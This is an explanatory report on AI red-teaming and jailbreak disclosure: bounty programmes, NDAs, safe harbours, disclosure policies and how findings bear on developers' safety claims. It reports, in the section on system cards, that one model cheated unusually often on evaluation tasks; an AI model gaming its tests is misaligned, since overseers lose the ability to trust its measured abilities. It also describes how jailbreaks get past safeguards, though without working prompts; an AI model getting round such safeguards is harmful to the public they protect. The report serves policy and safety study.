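# Disclosure of AI red-team findings and the credibility of developers' safety claims

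## What is a red-team finding, and which safety claims can it test?

AI red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may work for the system's developer, for a firm the developer hires, for a government or independently. They try, for example, to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions or to trick an AI agent into leaking its user's files, and they record what worked. Developers use the results to fix their products and to support public statements about how safe those products are, but the public sees only part of the results.

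*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security in the 1980s. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often together with the developer. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed practitioners and watched three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They found that most exercises follow the same routine: gather critical thinkers, give them access, invite them to draw out undesirable behaviour, then analyse the evidence to reduce that behaviour and test future models. Majumdar and colleagues think this is too narrow, because military red teams questioned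 whole plans while AI red teams mostly test a finished model. Disputes over developers' safety claims, however, are mostly about this narrower testing of finished models.

### The basic terms

Suppose a developer offers a cooking assistant and does not want it to give out dessert recipes. The measures meant to prevent this are called safeguards. Real safeguards come in layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists training the model to refuse, classifiers (separate automated filters) that monitor traffic, and later detection of abusive users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, describes a two-stage filter against misuse for hacking. A probe monitors the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block the request. If it is blocked, an older, less capable model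 answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic also sets the filter to block many requests that are probably innocent, a buffer it calls a safety margin.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. If a cooking assistant is meant to refuse requests for dessert recipes, a narrow jailbreak might get it to give a lemon tart recipe but no other dessert recipe, while a universal jailbreak would work for every dessert. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds minor jailbreaks, which only get content from the safety margin, such as a description of a fruit salad that the filter blocks as a precaution.

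Testers disagree about how much a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. For Fable 5's hacking safeguards, Anthropic required a universal jailbreak to unblock most or all cyber tasks at once. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that, from a fresh chat, got answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions in a set. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for answers to all five questions in a shorter set. A claim of "no universal jailbreak" therefore means little unless readers know which test it refers to.

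A finding is one documented weakness or failure. In the lemon tart example, the record consists of the prompt, the assistant's reply, the date and the model version. Search effort is the number of attempts and the hours, skill, access and money used to look for findings. Two pastry cooks with ordinary customer accounts who spend forty hours on 2,000 prompts have made a modest search. If 60 of the prompts produce a dessert recipe, the attack success rate is 3%.

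Such a rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. Anthropic reports that its automated red-teamer got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. The attacker had up to 400 turns per task and could rewind after a block. The 5% is therefore a share of tasks, and the share of individual prompts that succeeded could be far lower. These figures come from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests. The card for Fable 5 is more than 300 pages long.

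### Who looks for flaws, and with what access

- The developer's own staff can attack a model before release and build tools that outsiders lack. Anthropic's automated red-teamer, for example, runs on a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse harmful requests.
- Hired firms usually receive a list of tasks and a target that the developer picks. Those working on Fable 5 mostly attacked a variant of Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, according to Anthropic. One of them, 10a Labs, spent about 20 hours on a single ransomware task without success.
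- Government institutes get access by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) attacked the launch version of Fable 5's hacking safeguards and was still testing when the model came out. OpenAI describes AISI's work on its biological safeguards as a continuing collaboration, separate from any one launch.
- Bounty participants earn money for successes, under the sponsor's rules. In the contest that Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, they could not automate attacks through the programming interface or rewind a blocked conversation. OpenAI admits people to its biology bounty by application, and OpenAI has since made that programme private and doubled the top reward to $50,000.
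- Independent researchers have whatever a customer has, and choose their own questions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) set four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories.
- Rival companies test each other's models as customers or partners. Amazon, which builds its own models and also offers Claude through its cloud, employed the researchers whose report on Fable 5 led to a US order that took the model offline in June 2026.

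### Four kinds of safety claim

A single genuine jailbreak, however narrow, refutes the absolute claim that nobody can jailbreak a model. Large developers seldom make this claim in writing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) concedes that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer at present, and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. One narrow jailbreak therefore refutes a claim that Anthropic did not make. The other three kinds of claim all appear in that statement, and each needs different evidence to refute it.

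Some safety claims compare one model with others. Anthropic wrote that tests showed Fable 5's safeguards to be "substantially more effective than those of any previously deployed model". OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports refusal rates of 91.5% and 59%, respectively, on its own set of hacking jailbreak tests. To contradict a claim like this, a red-teamer has to run the same attacks with the same effort on both models and find that the newer one does no better. Jailbreaking only the newer model is not enough, because the older one may be vulnerable to the same attack and many others.

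*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) gives roughly the kind of counts needed to compare models. Hall's firm, 0DIN, which has a commercial interest in the subject, found 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. If the counts are right, they refute any absolute claim about Fable 5's resistance to jailbreaks and support the comparative claim, at least among Claude models. They may also make Fable 5 look more resistant than it is, since all 11 jailbreaks were known before launch and nobody had yet had time to design attacks for it.

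Anthropic's claim goes further and covers every developer's models, but there is less published support for that. The system card's section on hacking safeguards names only Claude models in its comparisons. AISI, whose results appear in the same section, warned that the time and effort it had needed did not measure the safeguards' relative robustness.

A search-based claim is a statement that people looked for something and did not find it. In June, Anthropic claimed that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. A universal jailbreak that a tester already had by that date would be evidence against the claim. One found in August would leave the June claim true but no longer very reassuring. Whether a finding contradicts the claim also depends on the definition of "universal". Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that drew answers to single questions about offensive hacking.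 About two days later, it could sometimes push the model through several steps of a malicious task, but not reliably through a whole one. That was not universal by Anthropic's standard, though a tester whose standard was a fixed list of questions, as in OpenAI's bounties, might have counted it.

Procedural claims are about the work done, as when Anthropic wrote that teams inside and outside the company had red-teamed Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. Such a claim can be checked only against records of the testing, such as logs, contracts and the testers' own accounts, and not by whether anyone finds a jailbreak. The public part of the Gray Swan bounty, for example, drew about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours, or about 36 seconds an attempt. Those attempts targeted Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, while Fable 5 itself was reserved for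 a smaller private contest that received 2,000 submissions. These details don't make the claim false, but they show that an hour of testing can mean several things. A reader who takes "thousands of hours" as evidence that the safeguards are strong is assuming a result that the claim doesn't state.

### The path of one finding

Suppose Mara, who enters bounties in her spare time, finds an odd phrasing that makes the cooking assistant write out the lemon tart recipe. She tries it four more times, and the assistant refuses each time. If she decides the success was a fluke, nobody else will ever hear of it. Her 300 earlier prompts, which all failed, have probably been lost already, although they are needed to interpret the one success because they show how much searching it took.

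Mara decides to report it, but many channels will not accept it. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems that excludes jailbreaks, which the company handles in occasional private campaigns (OpenAI, 2026). For attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, the behaviour must recur at least half the time. Under a rule like that, Mara's one success in five tries would not qualify. She might instead post it on social media, where people can see it but nobody has checked it, or keep it for a contest that pays.

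Suppose the developer accepts reports of this kind. Its staff triage Mara's report, deciding whether the finding is real, whether it is new, how much it matters and which team should handle it. OpenAI, for example, may reroute a submission between its safety and security programmes. The staff can close the report as a duplicate, out of scope or harmless. There is usually no public record of a closed report, even if the staff were wrong to close it.

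If they take it up, they look for a fix. Majumdar and colleagues say that a serious organisation tracks findings, ranks them by risk, puts mitigations in place, and verifies that the fixes cause no new problems. In the tart example, that means retraining the filter and then checking that customers can still get a recipe for bread. The finding can go undisclosed whether or not the flaw is fixed, because a developer that has fixed it may see nothing left to announce, and one that cannot fix it has a reason to keep quiet.

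Publication comes last, if it happens at all. Under coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, Mara tells the developer first and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Even then, the terms she signed may forbid her to write about the finding, or she may have lost interest. The developer may include her finding only as part of a percentage in the system card, where readers could not identify it. Neither the four-part routine that Singh and colleagues describe nor the list from Majumdar and colleagues includes publication as a step, so a red-team exercise can be complete and well run without the public learning anything from it.

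### Why a jailbreak is not an ordinary software bug

Coordinated disclosure began with software flaws and fits jailbreaks imperfectly. With an ordinary bug, the same input on the same version will usually trigger the same fault, so the developer can confirm a report in minutes. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Mara may honestly report a jailbreak that fails when the developer's staff try it. A low success rate can also mislead, because an attack that works on 3% of independent tries has a 78% chance of working at least once in fifty (1 − 0.97<sup>50</sup>).

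AI weaknesses also differ from software flaws in how they can be repaired. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out that a small code change often removes a software flaw, while many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. They admit that some flaws in computer processors and in the internet's routing system have also resisted repair for years. With a jailbreak, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer shifts a boundary that the system has learned, which has side effects. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it acknowledged that the classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Blocking one technique may not stop its variants, so Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers record the general class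 of attack as well as each particular version.

A flaw in one company's code normally affects only that company's product, unless others use the same component, in which case a list of components shows who is exposed. There is no such list for jailbreaks, so the only way to know whether a technique works on a model is to try it. It may work on several developers' models because they were trained on similar text by similar methods. Hall's 11 jailbreaks show techniques carrying over between successive models from one developer, which is weaker evidence than a test across companies would be. When a technique works on several companies' models, a developer that receives the report and fixes only its own model leaves the others vulnerable, and Sinha and colleagues expect disclosure to need more parties and longer delays.

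People can also disagree about whether anything failed. A program that crashes has gone wrong, but a model that helps somebody find a flaw in code may be doing what its developer intends. After Fable 5 returned to service, Anthropic published a list of what its hacking classifiers should block. The list includes writing ransomware, but it includes searching for vulnerabilities only where other widely available models could not easily find them. Whether an output breaks that second rule therefore depends on what other companies' models can do at the time. OpenAI will not pay for a jailbreak that yields only rude language or facts that a search engine would turn up. Singh and colleagues ask who gets to define problematic behaviour, and in practice the developer usually does, for its own product. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak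 shortly after the model's launch and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. Software security has an agreed scale for rating how serious a flaw is, but by the middle of 2026 Anthropic and its partners had only a draft of one for jailbreaks.

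## How do outside red-teamers decide what to report and what to publish?

Independent red-teamers decide what to do with a finding based on money, legal risk and the rules that developers set. Suppose Mara has now found a universal jailbreak of the cooking assistant that also works on a rival company's assistant.

- She can say nothing. That is free and safe for her, but both assistants stay open to the next person who finds the prompt.
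- If she tells the developer, it can fix the flaw and may pay her. She also admits to breaking its terms of use, and the developer may ask her to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), argue that the flaw is minor or never reply.
- She can warn the rival company or a government agency, which might not hear of the flaw otherwise. If she has already signed an NDA with the first developer, the warning may breach it.
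- Publishing after an embargo earns her credit, and the public learns of the flaw once the developer has had time to fix it. The two sides have to agree on a date, though, and somebody else may publish first.
- Publishing at once gets attention and puts pressure on the developer. It also hands every reader a working jailbreak, and it may cost Mara the bounty and her account.

She could also take it to an outside bounty firm, such as Hall's 0DIN.

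### How software security handled the same choice

People who find flaws in ordinary software have faced these options for decades. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has acted as a go-between. It takes their reports, works with all the affected companies on a fix, and then publishes an advisory.

Supporters of full disclosure published flaws immediately and in detail because they thought companies ignored private reports until customers complained. Companies objected that this helped attackers before anyone could install a fix. Coordinated disclosure emerged as a compromise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, stress that under this system no company can suppress a finding indefinitely.

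A deadline for publication matters a lot because without one, a company can delay a repair for as long as the finder is willing to wait. Anthropic sets deadlines when it reports flaws in other people's software. It aims to publish details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is out, unless it sees a compelling security reason to do otherwise.

The compromise still sometimes fails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who recently published six flaws in Microsoft products, and they present the case as a warning to companies that break their promises or threaten people who find flaws.

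### What 264 companies' policies cover

Few AI companies have stated whether they want reports of jailbreaks. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Woods and Li (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They drew the companies from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, so the sample ranges from developers of large models to makers of apps and data tools. They looked for each company's reporting policy in standard website contact files, on bounty platforms and through search engines, then checked the company's own site, and collected 168 documents in total.

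The researchers sorted the headings of each document into 15 standard elements, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. Only 48 companies mentioned AI weaknesses, and the researchers divided their statements on the subject into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. To check the labels, two researchers separately labelled the same 100 randomly chosen passages. Their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), and one researcher then labelled the rest.

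Of the 264 companies, 36% gave outsiders no way to report any flaw, 40% paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 8% gave only a contact address. Just 18% mentioned AI risks. Among developers of large models, 48% mentioned AI weaknesses or products, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

Piao and colleagues then grouped the companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | What it means |
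|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | The company states which AI reports it accepts, or where else to send them |
| Silent | 115 | The company takes reports, but its policy does not mention AI |
| Restrictive | 103 | The company has no channel, or it refuses AI reports |

Of those 103 "restrictive" companies, only seven explicitly turned AI reports away, and the other 96 had no channel. A company whose policy doesn't mention AI flaws may still fix them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has done so under such a policy.

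Even among companies that had thought about AI, few accepted reports of jailbreaks. The policies mentioned jailbreaks eleven times, and only three companies accepted them, which Piao and colleagues report as an eligibility rate of 27%. Those three companies make up about 1% of the whole sample. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data were in scope, as were nine of ten mentions of model extraction (stealing a model by querying it) and ten of fourteen mentions of prompt injection, in which planted text hijacks an AI system. Companies mostly accept AI flaws that resemble ordinary security failures or threaten their own property, but are much less willing to accept reports that a model produced something harmful.

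Some companies gave reasons for excluding various kinds of AI flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five cited difficulty reproducing it, four considered the risk low, and two said they had no way to patch it. Google wrote that a jailbreak "impacts a user's own session" and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The point about sessions makes sense if the concern is other customers, whose data the jailbreak does not touch, but less sense for weapons instructions, which could harm people who have never used the product.

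Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025 and had no access to private bounty programmes. Their study is therefore a good guide to what most AI companies publish, but not to the few large developers that have since set up special arrangements for jailbreaks.

### Where a finder can take a jailbreak now

As recently as August 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. That month Anthropic announced that it was expanding its invitation-only scheme and would pay up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

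Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (March 2026) offers rewards of up to $35,000. Applicants whom Anthropic accepts get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model protected by the current safeguards. They can submit reports at any time. Anthropic alone decides what a report is worth, using an internal grading rubric.

Participants must also sign an NDA. They may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but without Anthropic's consent they may not disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or describe the questions, safeguards or models. Anthropic may publish whatever they submit, with no further obligation to them. If Anthropic announced that its safeguards had held up well, a participant who knew otherwise could not contradict it in public without permission.

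OpenAI's biological bounty works similarly. It now runs continuously for GPT-5.6 and later models, and everyone accepted must sign an NDA (OpenAI, 2026). For the GPT-5.5 round, the NDA covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Anthropic handles hacking jailbreaks differently. After Fable 5 returned to service in July, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of the model's hacking safeguards through the bounty platform HackerOne. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, this channel pays nothing, but anyone can use it without signing an NDA. Submitters may publish once they coordinate the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

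Researchers can also email jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its main bug bounty, which covers its infrastructure and code, excludes them, but in the May 2026 version the company gives an address for them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that yields weapons information. The address makes that claim slightly too strong for Anthropic, but the company doesn't promise payment or a decision to those who use it.

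Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the official programmes at Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks altogether. Google directs people to the feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that users can flag a bad response but cannot explain how they produced it, get no acknowledgement and cannot track what happens next. SpaceXAI asks people to email its safety team.

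| Channel | Who can report | Top reward | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only that they take part, unless Anthropic agrees to more |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | No findings, under the NDA |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once the timing is coordinated |
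| Google, in-product feedback | Any user | None | No NDA to sign, and no agreed embargo |
| SpaceXAI, safety email | Anyone | None | No NDA to sign, and no agreed embargo |

The largest change to rewards since August concerns ordinary software flaws. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that OpenAI now pays more for flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex, with up to $100,000 before bonuses for an exceptional critical finding. A new loyalty scheme gives larger bonuses to finders at higher tiers. The $100,000 maximum is twice what OpenAI pays for a universal biological jailbreak, so someone who can find both has a clear financial reason to look for software bugs.

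Mara's prompt works on two companies' models, and the rules for reporting such a finding are hard to reconcile. If it were a biological jailbreak of both Claude and GPT-5.6, the top rewards would add up to $85,000. But once she submits it to Anthropic's bounty, she may not disclose it outside the programme without consent, and on a plain reading that includes telling OpenAI. Yet in its general disclosure policy, Anthropic asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position under the bounty NDAs legally ambiguous. Finders may therefore be least free to share the jailbreaks that affect the most models.

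### Do the NDAs protect the public or the developer?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the present agreements do more for developers' reputations than for public safety. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has reported jailbreaks himself. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. They accept that publishing findings too early could help somebody do serious harm, but argue that an embargo of a few months would address that risk, so a permanent ban must serve some other purpose.

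Anthropic's phrase about resolved jailbreaks is Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best evidence, because the danger that exists before a fix cannot justify silence after it. A developer could reply that fixes are seldom complete, since variants of the prompt may still work, and the original may work on another company's model. That is a good reason to keep the prompt secret for a long time, but a weak reason to hide that someone found a universal jailbreak, when they found it, or how long the developer took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also keep full prompts and harmful outputs under an NDA, so the disagreement is about these general facts, which would help the public judge a model without helping anyone attack it.

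Anthropic has relaxed confidentiality terms before, in a case where its own safeguards were not at issue. Companies in its Project Glasswing use its Mythos model to look for software flaws, and they had asked for confidentiality partly because they feared becoming targets. By May 2026, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026), Anthropic was letting them share findings with other companies, regulators, the media and the public, within the norms of responsible disclosure. The hacking channel for Fable 5 goes further, since it concerns weaknesses in Anthropic's own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, because Anthropic set it up after the US government had forced the model offline, and the timing is consistent with that explanation. Anthropic may also think that biological information is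 harder to contain once released, which would justify stricter terms for prompts and answers.

They also object that developers grade the reports themselves, often by rubrics that finders never see. A developer that advertises how well its model withstands testing has an interest in rating a successful attack as minor. Gleave's organisation has contacts at most large developers, but the authors still describe an uneven experience in which companies listen but dispute how serious the findings are, decide for themselves when to fix problems and don't promise to act.

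A shared scale would make the ratings easier to compare. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has released the first version of a scale for jailbreaks that bypass safeguards against hacking. The scale is less useful to finders if each developer still rates jailbreaks of its own model. In Anthropic's earlier draft, part of the severity rating depends on how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, and a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on that part. It would score higher if Mara published it. This is a sensible way to measure immediate danger, but a low rating for a confidential jailbreak does not mean that the safeguards performed well.

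Strict terms may also change who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote online comments about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty, including one from someone who works in the area and thought an NDA was too much to ask. A few comments are weak evidence, but the terms probably have some effect on academics, who build careers on what they publish, and on people who jailbreak models for recognition, many of whom post their findings on X, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

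### When nobody answers

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. By his account, he received only an automated reply, so he could not know whether anybody had read his report or judge whether it was safe to say more in public. Finders run this risk when they rely on a reporting address and the company has made no commitments about handling what they send. This is a single case described by the person who sent the report, so it cannot show how often companies ignore such emails.

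He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that plaintiffs could use a developer's own documentation of its model's risks to prove negligence. He and Gleave add that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. Anthropic lobbied against the bill.

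This shows that developers think about liability, but not that anyone left a report unanswered because of it. A small team with a full inbox would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal defence, because the sender can produce the email. A company that had received a detailed warning and done nothing might look worse in court than one that had investigated and failed to find a fix. Concern about liability better explains why a developer would rather have no reporting channel at all.

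### The developers' reasons

Anyone who has a jailbreak prompt can use it until the developer retrains its filter. This danger is developers' strongest reason for secrecy, and their critics share the concern. Developers also have a good reason to pay for private reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's view that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there is no legitimate, well-paid way to report it.

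The volume of reports is a more practical problem. It is not among the reasons for exclusion that Piao and colleagues collected, but the rules of Anthropic's main bug bounty suggest that it burdens staff. Only the first report of a flaw earns a reward, several flaws with the same cause count as one, and staff may close unproven reports written with AI. Anthropic also tells finders to expect it to close reports of one class of flaw in its coding tool as duplicates, because a broader fix is under way. When Anthropic itself reports flaws in other people's software, it tries not to send reports faster than the maintainers can handle them.

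Jailbreaks could produce far more reports than software bugs do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If one project can find that many, a developer that promised to investigate every submission would soon be reading variations on the same few ideas. It could reasonably accept only jailbreaks above some level of harm or ask finders to group variants together, and it wouldn't need a permanent NDA to do either.

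Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google considers a disclosure programme the wrong tool for problems with a model's content, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. OpenAI has similarly argued that such issues are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. These arguments have some force, because a bounty suits problems that have an owner, a fix and a date when they can be declared closed, and a general tendency to give harmful answers has none of these. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. After the Amazon report, Anthropic introduced a new classifier that it says stops one technique almost every time, which supports their reply for that technique.

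Even if Google is right about repairs, developers still have reason to accept the reports. A developer that cannot fix a weakness soon can watch for people using it or restrict the model. Piao and colleagues take a similar position on harmful content generally. They recommend that companies at least track it through dedicated reporting channels and monitoring, even if their bounties do not cover it.

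### Suspended accounts and safe harbours

Jailbreaking a commercial model usually breaks its terms of service, so anyone who reports a jailbreak may also be giving the developer evidence of their own violation. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued for extending that promise to AI safety research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts over public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended, without warning, the account of an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. Because a suspended researcher cannot continue the work, even a small risk of suspension can deter people. Developers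 could also sue under US laws against unauthorised computer access and against breaking technical copy protection. The researchers give examples from conventional security research and add that OpenAI tried to get a New York Times lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

Researchers who were campaigning to change the rules report that some red-teamers choose milder subjects than they otherwise would, some share results only with people they know, and some delay publication. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, and they point out that it leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. It may therefore understate how many people the rules deter, though the campaign also gave the researchers a reason to emphasize the problem.

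Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue testers, and a technical one, in which it promises not to close their accounts and offers an appeal if it does so by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly and keep the details private for an agreed time, usually 90 days. The researchers thought it essential that the developer not be the only judge of good faith. They also suggested that universities or other independent bodies could approve testers, so that access would not depend on whether the company liked them. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, and OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal. A year later, some of the same researchers wrote in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that none of the seven developers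 they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

Since then, safe harbours have become common in policies that mention AI. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of these policies, compared with 18% of those that do not mention AI. But most of the programmes leave jailbreaks out of scope, so a clause does not necessarily protect jailbreak research. Anthropic's May 2026 bug bounty policy generally presumes good faith if a tester follows the guidelines, but the company keeps "final and sole discretion" over whether the tester acted in good faith, wording that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave still consider it unclear whether such clauses cover people who report jailbreaks.

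More has changed for people a developer has approved. Participants in Anthropic's biological bounty have permission to attack its safeguards, using access the company supplies. Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program, which adjusts the safeguards on recent Claude models for legitimate security work. Independent researchers and bounty hunters can apply for its Defense Access tier. They must still follow the full usage policy, so the programme helps them use Claude for security work but does not give them general permission to attack Claude's safeguards. People who want to test a model on their own terms and publish the results are not much better protected than in 2024.

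### What researchers leave out of published papers

Researchers who publish usually withhold some details. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and published the success rates, scoring and code. He withheld the prompts that had worked because he thought their exact wording could help attackers more than it would help science. He also withheld the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, but offered summaries to verified safety researchers on request.

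He told none of the three developers before publication, reasoning that the general approaches were already in the literature and he had found no new technical flaw. Keeping the exact wording secret and not notifying the developers are both defensible decisions, but the reasons for them conflict. If the wording would help attackers enough to justify secrecy, it may also help developers train a filter, even when the idea behind it is old. Emailing each company would have taken little effort and revealed nothing to the public. But a duty to notify developers about every variation on a known method would slow research and add to the duplicate reports.

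The research organisation Transluce uses different criteria in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. A flaw qualifies for advance notice if people widely agree that it is undesirable, if malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and if a specific, feasible fix exists. Transluce expects a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify, including universal jailbreaks, and it treats most other problems with a model's behaviour separately. A flaw can qualify even if the method of exploiting it is well known. The condition about a fix matters because a delay protects the public only if the developer can use the time to repair the flaw.

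Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that researchers had very different ideas about when to notify a company and how much of an attack to publish. Policies like Transluce's make an organisation's practice predictable, and an AI Evaluator Forum standard now requires evaluators that follow it to publish such a policy. Independent authors still decide case by case. When they withhold the prompts, other researchers have to request the prompts before they can repeat the attack exactly, and so does a developer that received no report before it can check whether the jailbreak still works.

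## What do developers and their invited testers publish, and what do they leave out?

Researchers who work on their own, like Owiredu-Ashley, decide what to publish, but red-teamers who work for a developer or test at its invitation usually need its permission to publish their own reports. The developer describes their results in its system card.

Suppose the cooking assistant's developer hires a firm of pastry cooks to attack it for two weeks. In the system card, the developer later reports only that an outside firm red-teamed the assistant and that it fixed everything the firm found. Even if this is true, readers can't tell how many flaws the firm found, how many attempts it made, or whether it attacked the version that customers received.

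### Who writes the account of a test

The developer's staff write the card, including the parts about other people's tests. At OpenAI, David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for each major launch. He resigned in October 2026, complaining that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, of which Sol is the most capable. Its section on safeguards summarises a longer internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used when it recommended release. The public summary omits some details, including information that could help attackers.

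The card also covers work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI labels its paragraph on this work as a summary and links to METR's full report. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often on its software tasks, so METR did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust. OpenAI includes this result but adds a rather favourable explanation, suggesting that the cheating may reflect better instruction-following and training meant to make the model persistent.

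Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the GPT-5.6 safeguards. OpenAI describes their work without naming them, so readers cannot look for the testers' own accounts. OpenAI does publish some unfavourable results from outsiders. It reports, for example, that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing.

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the severity scale for jailbreaks, describes how its members use outside testers. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three purposes:

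- Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods and reasoning.
- Robustness testing means using different methods from the developer's, including attacks on the safeguards.
- Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or extra staff for its internal assessment.

A phrase like "external experts contributed to our testing" could describe any of these. If the experts only supplemented the developer's team, they may never have judged whether the developer's safety claim was true.

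The Forum recommends that reviewers of a developer's reasoning look for "selective use of supportive data" and for cases where absence of evidence is treated as evidence of absence. It also recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need. These recommendations can conflict, because a reviewer can spot selective use of data only by seeing the results the developer left out.

### When testers may publish for themselves

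OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Assessors may use their results in non-commercial research and publications, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and payment never depends on the result.

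One clause treats as confidential anything an assessor learns from a model, or a version of a model, that OpenAI has not released by the proposed publication date. If assessors find a flaw in an early version and the developer changes the model in response, the version they tested may never be released. Under a clause like this, they would need permission to describe the original flaw, even after the corrected model launches. Another excerpt lets most confidentiality duties lapse after two years, but not those covering trade secrets.

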